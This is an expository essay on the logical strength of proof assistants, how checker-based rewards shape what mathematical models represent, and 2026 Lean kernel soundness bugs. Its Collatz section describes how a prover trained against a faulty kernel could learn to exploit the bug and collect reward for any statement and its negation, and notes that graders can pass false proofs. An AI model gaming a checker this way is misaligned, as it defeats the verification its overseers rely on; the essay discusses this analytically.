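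The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians then confirmed the proof with several checkers. If they are right, Lean's theory proves the hypothesis, a Π1 sentence that people had long cited as possibly independent.

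Ordinary mathematics rarely goes beyond ZFC, and theorems about whole numbers seem to need much less. Friedman has conjectured that every theorem about finite objects published in the *Annals of Mathematics* is provable in a system far weaker than PA. A possible exception came out of the study of large cardinals. Richard Laver studied a family of finite multiplication tables with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rows. The first row of each table repeats, and the length of the repeating part grows very slowly, from 1 in the smallest table to 16 in the table with 512 rows. In the 1990s Laver used one of the strongest large-cardinal axioms to prove that this length grows without limit. Nobody has found a proof in ZFC or shown that there is none.

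### How small the known gap is

ZF can prove whether any given Turing machine with up to five states halts, since BusyBeaverWiki notes that the proof of BB(5) uses no technique that ZF could not formalise. For six states, about 33 billion machines need checking, and 1,064 of them, or about one in thirty million, remained unresolved at the end of July 2026. This proportion makes the progress look greater than it is, because most small machines do nothing interesting.

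Some of the unresolved machines are hard, but nobody has shown that any of them is undecidable in ZFC. One, nicknamed Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The machine stops only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. In a simple probabilistic model, the chance of this is about 10 to the power −224 million. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), though Brady's failed prediction about BB(5) is a reason for caution.

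For a system as strong as Lean's theory, there are therefore few known cases where the truth and provability readings differ. These are mainly consistency statements and reflection principles, Friedman's statements if his unpublished results are correct, and values such as BB(493). Lean's theory proves both Goodstein's theorem and the colouring theorem, so they are not among these cases. A model that proves ordinary theorems in Lean could complete its training without encountering a statement on which the readings are known to differ.

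Such cases must exist, however, if Lean's theory is consistent, because Gödel's theorems apply to it. In that case, the smallest Turing machine that runs forever but cannot be proved to do so in the theory has between 6 and 493 states, and it might be a machine that someone studies for its own sake.

The truth and provability readings differ even where truth and provability agree. Suppose a model represents that BB(5) is 47,176,870, and someone shows it a five-state machine that has been running for 50 million steps. On the truth reading, it follows immediately that the machine will never stop. On the provability reading, the model represents only that a proof exists, so predicting that the machine will never stop also requires assuming that Lean's theory is consistent. Which reading is correct depends on how the model uses that state, so the question remains open even if truth and provability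 agree on every statement in the model's training.

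## What different proof assistants can prove (1997 to 2026)

On the provability reading, a model that learned from Lean's checks represents 17 + 18 = 35 as derivable in Lean's theory. A model that learned from Mizar, a proof assistant that began in Poland in 1973, would represent the same sum as derivable in Mizar's theory. What a model represents would then depend on its checker, and two models that give the same answer would represent different claims. How plausible this is depends on how much the theories behind proof assistants differ, and on which statements.

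### Six proof assistants

The rows run roughly from the weakest system to the strongest. "Excluded middle" is the law "p or not p".

| Proof assistant | Foundation | Optional axioms | Known strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Martin-Löf type theory, without excluded middle | Excluded middle; univalence | Core theory far below ZFC; exact strength of the full system unknown |
| Isabelle/HOL | Higher-order logic with infinity and choice | Set-theoretic axioms, in an add-on library | Below ZFC, which proves it consistent |
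| Metamath | Whatever axioms the user states; the main library uses ZFC | Tarski–Grothendieck axiom | ZFC |
| Rocq | Calculus of Inductive Constructions | Excluded middle, choice, univalence and others | ZFC∞ for the core theory with excluded middle and choice |
| Lean | A close relative of Rocq's theory | Propositional extensionality, quotients, choice | ZFC∞ with all three |
| Mizar | Tarski–Grothendieck set theory | None in regular use | Above ZFC∞ |

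Under the Tarski–Grothendieck axiom, every set belongs to a larger set closed under the usual ways of forming sets, which amounts to having an inaccessible cardinal above every cardinal.

What a type theory can prove depends heavily on its optional axioms. According to *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026), the calculus behind Lean cannot prove excluded middle by itself, and Lean derives it from the axiom of choice. Rathjen (2016), in *Proof Theory of Constructive Systems*, shows how weak Martin-Löf type theory is without such axioms. Although it has infinitely many universes, its theorems about numbers correspond to a tiny part of second-order arithmetic, which is itself a tiny part of ZF. Most of its strength comes from its inductive types, and much less from its universes. In Lean, by contrast, each universe adds about as much strength as an inaccessible cardinal.

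### How a universe does the work of an inaccessible cardinal

Set theorists build sets in stages. Stage 0 is empty, each successor stage consists of all subsets of the stage before it, and the stage at a limit ordinal is the union of all earlier stages. An uncountable cardinal κ is *inaccessible* if every set with fewer than κ members has fewer than κ subsets, and the union of fewer than κ sets, each with fewer than κ members, has fewer than κ members. Stage κ, written V_κ, is then closed under the set-building operations in ZFC's axioms, so it satisfies ZFC. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists unless ZFC is inconsistent.

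Lean's first universe, Type 0, has similar properties. It contains Nat. If it contains A and B, it contains the type of functions from A to B. If it contains A, and F assigns a type in Type 0 to each object a of A, it also contains the type that combines all the F(a). Type 0 does not contain itself, but Type 1 contains it and is closed under the same operations.

Mario Carneiro used this similarity to interpret Lean in set theory in his 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*. He interpreted each universe as a stage V_κ for an inaccessible κ, and each statement as either the empty set (false) or a set with one member, which represents all its proofs (true). Each Lean proof mentions finitely many universes, so finitely many inaccessible cardinals are enough to interpret it. *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) also builds each universe of its model from an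 inaccessible cardinal.

Benjamin Werner had gone in the other direction in *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997), using an idea of Peter Aczel's. A set becomes a tree with one branch for each member, and each branch leads to the tree for that member. The empty set is a tree with no branches, and {∅} is a tree with one branch that leads to that tree. Two trees count as the same set if every branch of each leads to the same set as some branch of the other, so repeated members make no difference.

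The branches of a tree are labelled by the elements of a type A in Type 0. A subset of the tree corresponds to a function from A to Prop, the type of statements. In Lean, a statement is in Prop no matter what it quantifies over, so the type of these functions is also in Type 0 and can label the branches of the power set. With labels from Type 1, one can build a single tree whose members are all the trees with labels from Type 0. This tree behaves like V_κ for an inaccessible κ. According to Carneiro's *CIC + EM + Con(ZF)* (2026), a theory with choice and n + 2 universes interprets ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals.

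### Do Lean and set theory prove the same theorems?

Werner's and Carneiro's constructions together show that Lean's theory and ZFC∞ are equiconsistent, meaning that each is consistent exactly when the other is. Rute (2025) asked whether they also prove the same theorems about numbers in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, a Lean forum post of 31 December, and admitted to having more or less assumed so. Equiconsistency does not guarantee this, because ZFC and ZFC plus "ZFC derives a contradiction" are equiconsistent but have different theorems.

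Bresolin and Mamino proved in 2026 that the answer is yes, for a larger class of sentences than Rute had first asked about. Their theorem covers *second-order arithmetic*, whose sentences concern whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A set of whole numbers can encode a real number or a continuous function, so this language can express most of everyday analysis. It cannot generalise over all functions from real numbers to real numbers, and it cannot express the continuum hypothesis, which concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers.

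The theorem depends on how one translates a sentence into each system. In set theory the whole numbers are the finite ordinals, where 0 is ∅, 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1} and so on. In Lean they are the objects of type Nat. Bresolin and Mamino used Nat because it is what Lean's users mean by numbers, although the proof would have been easier with the finite ordinals among Werner's trees. With these usual translations, ZFC∞ proves a sentence of second-order arithmetic if and only if Lean's theory does.

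**From set theory to Lean.** Suppose ZFC∞ derives a sentence φ. The proof uses finitely many axioms, so ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals derives φ for some n. Lean proves that Werner's trees, with enough universes, satisfy those axioms, so it proves that φ holds of the finite ordinals among the trees. To carry φ over to Nat, Bresolin and Mamino match each object of Nat with the tree for the corresponding ordinal, and each set of these objects with a tree of such ordinals. They show that the matching leaves nothing out on either side and respects addition and multiplication. It follows, by induction on how φ is built up, that φ holds of the trees exactly when it holds of Nat.

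Equal consistency does not guarantee this matching. It fails for the structure that Lean can build for ZFC plus "ZFC derives a contradiction", because that structure has extra elements that match nothing in Nat.

**From Lean to set theory.** If Lean's theory derives φ, Carneiro's interpretation turns the proof into a member of the set that interprets φ, so that set is not empty. The remaining step is to show in ordinary set theory that this set is nonempty exactly when φ holds. Carneiro had worked out his interpretation for a fragment of Lean in which tree-like types replace most other inductive types, so Bresolin and Mamino first rebuild Nat inside the fragment. They calculate that the interpretation of the resulting type is a countable set whose addition and multiplication agree with those of the finite ordinals. Another induction on φ then proves the equivalence, so ZFC with n inaccessible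 cardinals, for some n, derives φ.

Lean has checked the step from the trees to Nat. The argument from Lean to set theory exists only on paper. Checking it by machine would mean formalising Carneiro's interpretation, for example in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle for set theory. This would yield a program that, if practical, could turn Lean proofs of such sentences into set-theoretic proofs that anyone could check independently.

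#### One axiom or infinitely many

The abstract of Bresolin and Mamino's paper describes ZFC∞ as ZFC with "there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals". Reading this as a single axiom would make the theorem false, provided the resulting system is consistent. If there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, then for each n some stage V_κ satisfies ZFC and contains n of them, so ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. A contradiction in ZFC∞ would use only finitely many axioms, so it would already appear in one of these systems. ZFC with the single axiom therefore proves that ZFC∞ is consistent. If Lean's theory also proved this, it could use Carneiro's interpretation to prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

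The theorem is correct when ZFC∞ has a separate axiom for each n, stating that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. The proof uses ZFC∞ in that form, since it always works with a particular n. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on a Lean checker written in Lean, also states Carneiro's 2019 result in terms of n inaccessible cardinals for each n.

### Lean without the axiom of choice

Some users avoid the axiom of choice. Until recently, Lean with excluded middle but without choice seemed far weaker than ZF because of *replacement*, the axiom that if a condition picks out exactly one set for each member of a set s, then those sets form a set. To build the corresponding tree, Lean needs a function that sends each branch label to a tree. A proof that exactly one suitable tree exists for each label does not provide this function, because Lean generally doesn't let a function extract an object from the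 proof of a statement. Choice supplies the function. Without choice, it is clear only that the trees satisfy Zermelo's older axioms, which lack replacement.

In September 2026 Carneiro showed that Lean can still prove ZF consistent. Lean allows a few exceptions to the ban on extraction, including one for *accessibility*. An object is accessible under a relation if everything that comes before it is accessible, so a proof that an object is accessible shows that every descent from it ends. A Lean function can recurse on such a proof.

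Carneiro used this to build ordinals that a statement describes without constructing. Replacement needs an ordinal above the ranks of all the sets involved, where a set's rank is roughly the stage at which it appears. For each rank, the construction specifies a tree of smaller ordinals leading up to it. The recursion proceeds up this tree without determining which branches exist, because a nonexistent branch contributes only the empty set.

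The difficult case is a limit ordinal, where the recursion needs a collection of smaller ordinals with no upper bound below the limit. Choosing such a collection would reintroduce the axiom of choice. Carneiro instead used every such collection that a formula can define from sets of lower rank. If some limit ordinal ρ above ω has no such definable collection, then V_ρ satisfies replacement for every formula and is a model of ZF. If every limit ordinal above ω has one, the recursion always works, and the trees as a whole satisfy ZF. In either case ZF has a model, so it is consistent.

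The proof takes about 2,000 lines and, according to Lean's axiom check, uses no axioms, because excluded middle is a hypothesis of the theorem. Carneiro worked with Anthropic's Claude models, which proposed the recursion and wrote most of the code. Several of their earlier arguments were wrong, and one gap was found only during formalisation, so the result rests on Lean's check, not on the models' reasoning.

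If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove this choice-free theory consistent. Trainers who removed choice from Lean's axioms but let models assume excluded middle would therefore still reward a proof of ZF's consistency. Carneiro expects the choice-free theory with n + 2 universes to match ZF with n inaccessible cardinals, but has not checked this.

### Three ways for checkers to disagree

Lean's theory proves the consistency of ZFC, the basis of Metamath's main library, which ZFC itself cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. Mizar's theory proves that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals exist, and so proves that ZFC∞ is consistent and hence that Lean's theory is too. In both cases, the weaker system can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, as long as it proves no false Σ1 sentence. A model trained with Mizar can therefore earn rewards for proving statements that a model trained with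 Lean cannot, though neither checker accepts anything that the other refutes.

**Conflicting principles.** Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. This conflicts with the *univalence axiom*, proposed by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, which says that the proofs that two types are equal correspond to the ways of matching their objects one to one. The type Bool has two objects, true and false, and can be matched with itself either by keeping each object where it is or by swapping them. Univalence therefore gives two proofs of Bool = Bool. A proof that two types are equal lets one carry objects from one type to the other, and here one proof carries true to true while the other carries it to false. Lean would treat these two proofs as equal, which would make true equal false, so adding univalence to Lean produces a contradiction.

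Agda users can prove that equality proofs are unique in its ordinary mode and can prove univalence in its cubical mode. Rocq's core theory proves neither, but a user can consistently add either one as an axiom, but not both.

This conflict does not affect the whole numbers, because proofs of an equation between two whole numbers are unique even with univalence. Rathjen also compares an extensional form of Martin-Löf type theory, in which equality proofs are unique, with the usual form plus univalence. The two theories have the same strength and prove the same Π2 sentences, a class that includes the twin prime conjecture.

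**Library conventions.** Lean accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0. A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, and Mathlib defines division by 0 to return 0. Metamath's main library defines division only for nonzero divisors, so 1/0 evaluates to the empty set, which is not a number. The slash stands for a different function in each library. A Metamath user could define Lean's division and prove that 1/0 = 0 under that definition, and a Lean user could prove that no number times 0 equals 1.

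### What survives translation

To determine whether two proof assistants contradict each other, one must first translate statements from one into the other. "Equality proofs are unique" has no counterpart in Metamath, where statements cannot refer to proofs. "1/0 = 0" keeps its truth value if one translates the definitions, but not if one translates only the symbols. Sentences about whole numbers take almost no work to translate. Bresolin and Mamino remark that writing such a sentence in Lean takes little more than copying the formula.

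A system is *arithmetically sound* if every sentence it derives about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is true. Two such systems can never contradict each other about these numbers, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true of them.

The classical systems in the table cannot contradict each other about numbers if the strongest of them, Mizar's theory, is consistent, which is an even weaker assumption. ZFC proves everything that Isabelle/HOL proves about numbers, ZFC∞ proves everything that ZFC proves, Lean's theory proves the same statements about numbers as ZFC∞, and Mizar's theory includes ZFC∞. If any two of these systems contradicted each other about numbers, Mizar's theory would therefore prove both statements and be inconsistent.

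If two consistent systems contradict each other about numbers, at least one of them proves a false statement, and if the disputed sentence is Π1, we can tell which one. For example, Lean's theory proves that ZFC is consistent, which is a Π1 sentence, while ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" proves the opposite. If Lean's theory is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true, so the second system is wrong.

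These results bear on the idea that a model's content is relative to its checker. The idea works well for equality proofs and for 1/0, where a model that treats 1/0 = 0 as settled is right about Lean's division, though not about ordinary division, which textbooks correctly leave undefined at 0. For numbers, the idea must also explain why a theorem that a model was rewarded for proving in Lean can be carried straight over to Mizar, although "Lean's theory derives it" and "Mizar's theory derives it" are different claims. A defender can answer this well without appealing to truth, because Mizar's theory includes ZFC∞ and so derives everything about numbers that Lean's theory derives.

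Suppose that trainers give a Lean-trained model access to a checker that conflicts with Lean, such as one for ZFC plus "ZFC derives a contradiction", which accepts a one-line proof that ZFC is inconsistent. If the model's states represent only what each system derives, the model has learned a new fact about a second system and has no reason to revise anything. If they represent what is true of numbers, it now holds two incompatible claims and should distrust one of the checkers. Trainers could observe how the model responds. The response would be evidence of what its states represent, but not proof, since a model that has read about such systems might distrust the new checker for that reason alone.

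### Tolerance towards foundations

Carnap's principle of tolerance lets anyone choose the rules of a language, and a pluralist can apply it to proof assistants. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that every consistent mathematical theory is true of its own subject matter. On this view, whether the continuum hypothesis is true depends on the theory, much as whether parallel lines ever meet depends on the geometry. The remaining question is the practical one of which theory to use.

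Differences in the meaning of words describe much of the disagreement between proof checkers well. New Foundations, a set theory that the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, has a set of all sets, while ZFC proves that there is none. According to *New Foundations is consistent*, the description of a Lean project, its contributors constructed a model of a related theory in Lean, and an argument on paper then shows that New Foundations is consistent. Lean has therefore helped to show that a theory is consistent even though it contradicts the set theory that Lean's users practise. We can say that "set" means different things in the two theories without rejecting any of these results.

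The same tolerance is harder to accept for numbers. If ZFC is consistent, the pluralist must count ZFC plus "ZFC derives a contradiction" as true of its own "numbers". Warren's defence of such systems faced the problem that calling a theory consistent is already a claim about ordinary, finite proofs, and the pluralist faces it too. If the notion of a finite proof is fixed, so is the truth value of every Π1 sentence, whatever checker one chooses. The most defensible version of pluralism therefore tolerates only arithmetically sound systems. It lets mathematicians choose between univalence and unique equality proofs, but it judges a checker by whether what it proves about numbers is true, which the checker's acceptance of a proof does not settle.

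### Is there only one way to get stronger?

The classical systems in the table line up by strength, and set theorists have noticed the same pattern among much stronger axioms. Theory S is below theory T in *consistency strength* if a fixed base theory, such as ZFC, proves "if T is consistent, then S is consistent". *Nonlinearity and Illfoundedness in the Hierarchy of Large Cardinal Consistency Strength* (Hamkins, 2022) collects statements from John Steel, Peter Koellner, Harvey Friedman and others that all natural theories fall into a single line, which Steel calls "one road upward". If that is right, trainers who strengthen a checker with natural axioms choose only how far up this line to go.

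Logicians have long known of pairs of theories that are not comparable in this way, but they built them from self-referential sentences like Rosser's, which set theorists dismiss as artificial. Hamkins looked for more natural examples. One is a *cautious* list of ZFC's axioms, which stops if the axioms so far yield a proof that ZFC is inconsistent. As long as ZFC does not prove its own inconsistency, the list never stops and contains exactly the axioms of ZFC. Yet its consistency strength is lower than ZFC's, because ZFC cannot rule out that the list stops, and ZFC proves that any finite part of itself is consistent. Hamkins also used other stopping conditions to get lists that are not comparable with one another.

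These lists all define the same theory, so checkers built on them would accept the same proofs. They differ only in how they describe the axioms, like the variant descriptions of PA with Goldbach's conjecture built in.

Another of Hamkins's examples affects what a checker would accept. Let f be a program that searches for a proof, in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, that f will not behave in some particular way, and then behaves in that way if it finds one. For each number k, let there be an axiom saying "there are at least as many inaccessible cardinals as f takes steps on input k". If the theory f searches is consistent, f never finds such a proof, so it runs forever on every input and all these axioms require infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. But ZFC cannot prove that f runs forever, so it cannot prove that the axioms are equivalent, and Hamkins shows that no two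 of them are comparable in consistency strength.

Each axiom yields at least n inaccessible cardinals for every particular n, because ZFC can check that f is still running after n steps. So each gives a system that includes ZFC∞ and proves everything about numbers that Lean's theory does. Lean's theory can therefore be extended in infinitely many directions immediately above it. Steel could still object that nobody would adopt such an axiom except to make this point, and Hamkins answers that "natural" then has no clear meaning.

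Even so, these extensions do not contradict one another about numbers. They all follow from the axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, so if two of them proved contradictory claims, ZFC with that axiom would be inconsistent. Trainers who extended Lean's theory in different directions would reward different theorems, but a model could learn from all their checkers without having to reject any theorem.

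## Training models with a proof checker (2020 to 2026)

Developers began pairing large language models with proof checkers around 2020. OpenAI's GPT-f wrote proofs for Metamath one step at a time. A search program followed the most promising steps, and an attempt counted only if Metamath's verifier accepted the finished proof. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 GPT-f proofs that were shorter than the existing ones were added to Metamath's main library.

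GPT-f learned mainly by predicting the next step of a proof. Meta's hypertree proof search (2022) also learned from its own searches. A proof step often splits a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs, so each branch of the search can lead to a group of goals. One model proposed steps, and another, the critic, scored goals to direct the search. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the developers periodically updated both models on data from earlier searches. The system solved 41% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition and course-level problems.

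### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind applied the same loop on a much larger scale with its prover AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play.

The loop needs a large supply of statements to prove, and people had formalised too few. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini model to translate ordinary problems into Lean. The translator wrote many versions of each problem, turning about one million problems into 80 million Lean statements. An unfaithful translation can still be useful, because the reward depends only on the formal statement. If the translator drops a condition and makes a statement false, AlphaProof can earn a reward by disproving it.

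AlphaProof's network has about three billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It first trained on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), then on 300,000 examples that pair a proof state with a suitable tactic. A proof state lists the remaining goals and the available assumptions. Given a state, the network suggests tactics and scores the state. A search then tries the tactics in Lean, which returns an error or a new state, and concentrates on the branches that look best. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the proof's tactics in the same states.

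The score estimates the total reward still to come in the search, as values do in reinforcement learning. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a score near zero predicts that few tactics remain. *Reap* (2026), which presents a later prover with a similar search, tested the effect of such a score by setting it to zero everywhere. Both versions solved 193 of the same problems, but the successful proofs averaged 17.4 tactics without the score and were shorter with it.

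This score estimates how soon this particular searcher will finish, which depends on the searcher's skill. A defender of the provability reading might cite it as an explicit estimate of provability inside a prover, but derivability does not depend on that skill. A false statement and a true but very hard one can both score badly, and only a successful disproof distinguishes them.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), after people had translated the problems by hand. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1 asked for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. AlphaProof generates candidate answers and tries to prove or disprove each one. The answer "all integers" would be wrong, because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple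 of 2. The correct answer is the even integers.

AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations on a problem, proved or disproved the ones it could, and learned from the accepted proofs until it could solve the original. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that it generated millions of variations.

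AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The systems needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

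### Later provers

Many later provers write a whole proof before Lean checks it. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024) and Leanabell-Prover (2025) base the reward on whether Lean accepts the proof. Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) adds *expert iteration*, in which trainers collect the accepted proofs and train the model to imitate them. The model receives no score in that step, but a statement still contributes to training only if Lean has accepted a proof of it.

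Results have improved quickly. Seed-Prover (2025) solved 243 of miniF2F's 244 test problems. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. However, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved only 33% of a PhD-level benchmark.

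Numina-Lean-Agent uses Claude Code, a general programming agent, instead of a prover trained for the task, and gives it access to Lean and a search engine for theorems. A model's skill at writing Lean proofs is therefore not evidence that it learned mathematics mainly from rewards from a proof checker.

### Rewards that do not need a formal proof

General-purpose models also learn mathematics from rewards that don't involve a proof assistant. If a problem has a short answer, such as a number, a program can compare the model's answer with the known one. This doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2025) explains that formal proofs can be checked mechanically because they use a fixed set of rules, whereas checking a prose proof requires understanding each step.

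Trainers can instead give the prose proof to a grader, often another model, as the AI company MiniMax did for its M3 model. Sawant's summary of the method, *MaxProof* (2026), explains that prose proofs have no ground truth that a computer can run, so the designers tried to make the reward itself reliable. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that M3, with an added search procedure, exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on the problems of the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad.

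| Reward | What earns it | What can never earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant's verdict | An accepted proof of the statement, or of its negation | A statement that the system neither proves nor refutes |
| Known final answer | An answer that matches the one on file | A question with no answer on file, or a correct answer where the file is wrong |
| Grader's verdict | A prose proof that the grader passes | A statement for which the grader would pass no proof |

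The table assumes that the proof assistant has no bugs. With either of the other rewards, a model can earn credit for truths that Lean's theory cannot prove. For example, trainers could ask whether a program that searches for a proof of False in Lean's theory will ever stop, and store "no" as the reference answer. If the theory is consistent, a model that answers "no" is rewarded for a truth it could not have proved in Lean.

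A grader could also accept a prose proof that Lean's theory is consistent, based on Carneiro's interpretation of Lean in set theory. The grader would have to grant the proof's assumption that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals exist.

These rewards are more prone to error. An answer key rewards a correct answer that the model reached by faulty reasoning, and a careless grader rewards false claims. If a grader is a fixed program, a machine could run it on every possible text and list the statements for which it accepts some proof. No machine can list exactly the truths of arithmetic, so the grader either rejects every proof of some arithmetical truth or accepts a purported proof of some falsehood. The gap premise concerns Lean, but every grader that is a fixed program has a similar gap.

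### Three statements under a Lean reward

Suppose trainers ask a model to try eight times to prove a statement and eight times to disprove it. Each accepted attempt scores 1 and the rest score 0. Suppose also that the kernel has no bugs and that the trainers reject any proof that uses `sorry` or adds an axiom.

#### An ordinary theorem

A model might make eight attempts to prove in Lean that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and eight to disprove it. Checking the cases one at a time fails because there are infinitely many. Induction succeeds because the statement holds for 0, and moving from n to n + 1 adds 2(n + 1), which is even. If two of the eight proof attempts succeed by induction, the group rule described earlier scores them above the failed attempts, and training makes induction more likely on such problems. A disproof would have to derive that n² + n is odd for some n. If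 Lean's theory is consistent, no such derivation exists, so all eight attempts to disprove the statement score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

#### The continuum hypothesis

With Mathlib's definitions, the continuum hypothesis (CH) is a short statement:

```
∀ s : Set ℝ, s.Countable ∨ Nonempty (s ≃ ℝ)
```

Here s ≃ ℝ is the type of one-to-one matchings between s and the real numbers. Levy and Solovay's result implies that Lean's theory, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes CH, so all sixteen attempts score 0.

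Finer rewards, such as Kim and Yun's rewards for individual steps, do not change this. An attempt to prove CH could earn credit for correctly beginning with the assumption that s is uncountable. But that step is valid in a proof of any theorem about uncountable sets, so the credit is no evidence for CH.

A model trained on variations of the target problem, as AlphaProof was at the Olympiad, would also earn rewards without solving the problem itself. One natural variation of CH says that every closed set of real numbers (one that contains all its limit points) is either countable or the same size as the set of all real numbers. Cantor proved this in the 1880s, and it can be proved in Lean. The model could prove results about larger and larger families of sets and still score 0 on CH.

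#### The consistency of Lean's theory

The third statement encodes the claim that Lean's theory has no proof of False. If the theory is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of this statement, so the eight attempts to prove it score 0. A disproof would be a proof of a false Σ1 sentence, so if we also assume that the theory proves no such sentence, the attempts to disprove the statement score 0 too.

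#### Why a score of zero is uninformative

AlphaProof failed on the two combinatorics problems of the 2024 Olympiad, although both have ordinary proofs. Its attempts at them earned no reward, just as attempts to prove the continuum hypothesis, which is independent of Lean's axioms, would have earned none. Every attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean also earned no reward until 2026, but if the proof announced in November is correct, the hypothesis was provable in Lean's theory all along.

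By Church's theorem, more attempts would not, in general, settle whether an unproved statement is unprovable or only hard to prove. A score like AlphaProof's, which predicts how much work remains, can at most indicate that a statement is very far from a proof, and a hard theorem may get the same score.

A model can still earn a reward for proving that a statement is independent, because the claim of independence can itself be a theorem. Han and van Doorn, for example, proved in Lean that ZFC does not decide CH. Lean's theory also derives "if Lean's theory is consistent, then it does not derive its own consistency", so a proof of that conditional would score 1. Checker reward can therefore teach a model that a statement is unprovable in a given theory, but only when someone sets its unprovability as a separate problem.

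### What developers do not disclose

DeepMind published the size of AlphaProof's network, the number of statements it trained on and the stages of its training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of leading general models publish much less about how those models learn mathematics. Outsiders do not know what share of the rewards comes from a proof assistant, which axioms the trainers allow, how often graders pass bad proofs, or what happens to problems that no attempt solves. Jiang and colleagues note that developers vary in how much they disclose about the internals of their reasoning models, and argue that developers must report how they define the reward before anyone can credit reinforcement learning with an improvement.

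The missing details matter for the reward premise that training reinforces a model's state about p exactly when the proof assistant accepts a proof of p. This describes the reinforcement stage of a specialised prover fairly well, but it describes much less of a general model's training, which also includes answer keys, graders and large amounts of text about CH and consistency. Even AlphaProof trained on 300 billion tokens before it received any reward from Lean.

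## What it shows when a checker accepts a proof: the Collatz and Riemann cases (2026)

Lean's acceptance of a proof is usually good evidence that the statement is provable in Lean's theory, and often that it is true. Both inferences rest on assumptions, one of which failed in July 2026.

### A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

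On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the problem. Lean's developers issued a fix one hour later, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on a discussion site. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the kernel did not fully check one kind of definition.

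Every statement follows from False, so the same error would also have let the checker accept a proof of the conjecture. Kumar's files are therefore not evidence for or against the conjecture.

Cautious users also run a second checker, such as nanoda. Nanoda did not share the kernel's error, but an older version had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could get past both the kernel and that version. Someone else had already reported nanoda's error, and its developers had fixed it shortly before.

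The error was in Lean's kernel, which left out a check that Lean's theory requires. The fix made the kernel follow the theory again. The "disproof" was accepted by the kernel but can't be derived in the theory, unless the theory itself has a flaw that nobody has found.

A different kernel error had come to light days before. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the notes for Lean (2026) record a fix on 22 July. Unlike the Collatz error, it did not affect the procedure the developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

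Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that kernels written in several programming languages protect against such errors, because a mistake in one is unlikely to occur in another. The argument is good for accidental errors but weaker when a person or a model searches for a file that passes every checker, since that file can exploit a different mistake in each.

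Training is a search of this kind, because it favours whatever the checker accepts. A prover trained against the faulty kernel could in principle have learned to exploit the error and earned full reward for any statement and its negation. The reward premise would still have been true of this training, since it is about acceptance. But derivability explains a model's rewards only when the model earns them with genuine proofs.

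### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number s above 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to all complex numbers except 1. Its zeros, the inputs where it equals 0, determine how far the count of primes strays from a smooth estimate. The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are zeros, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

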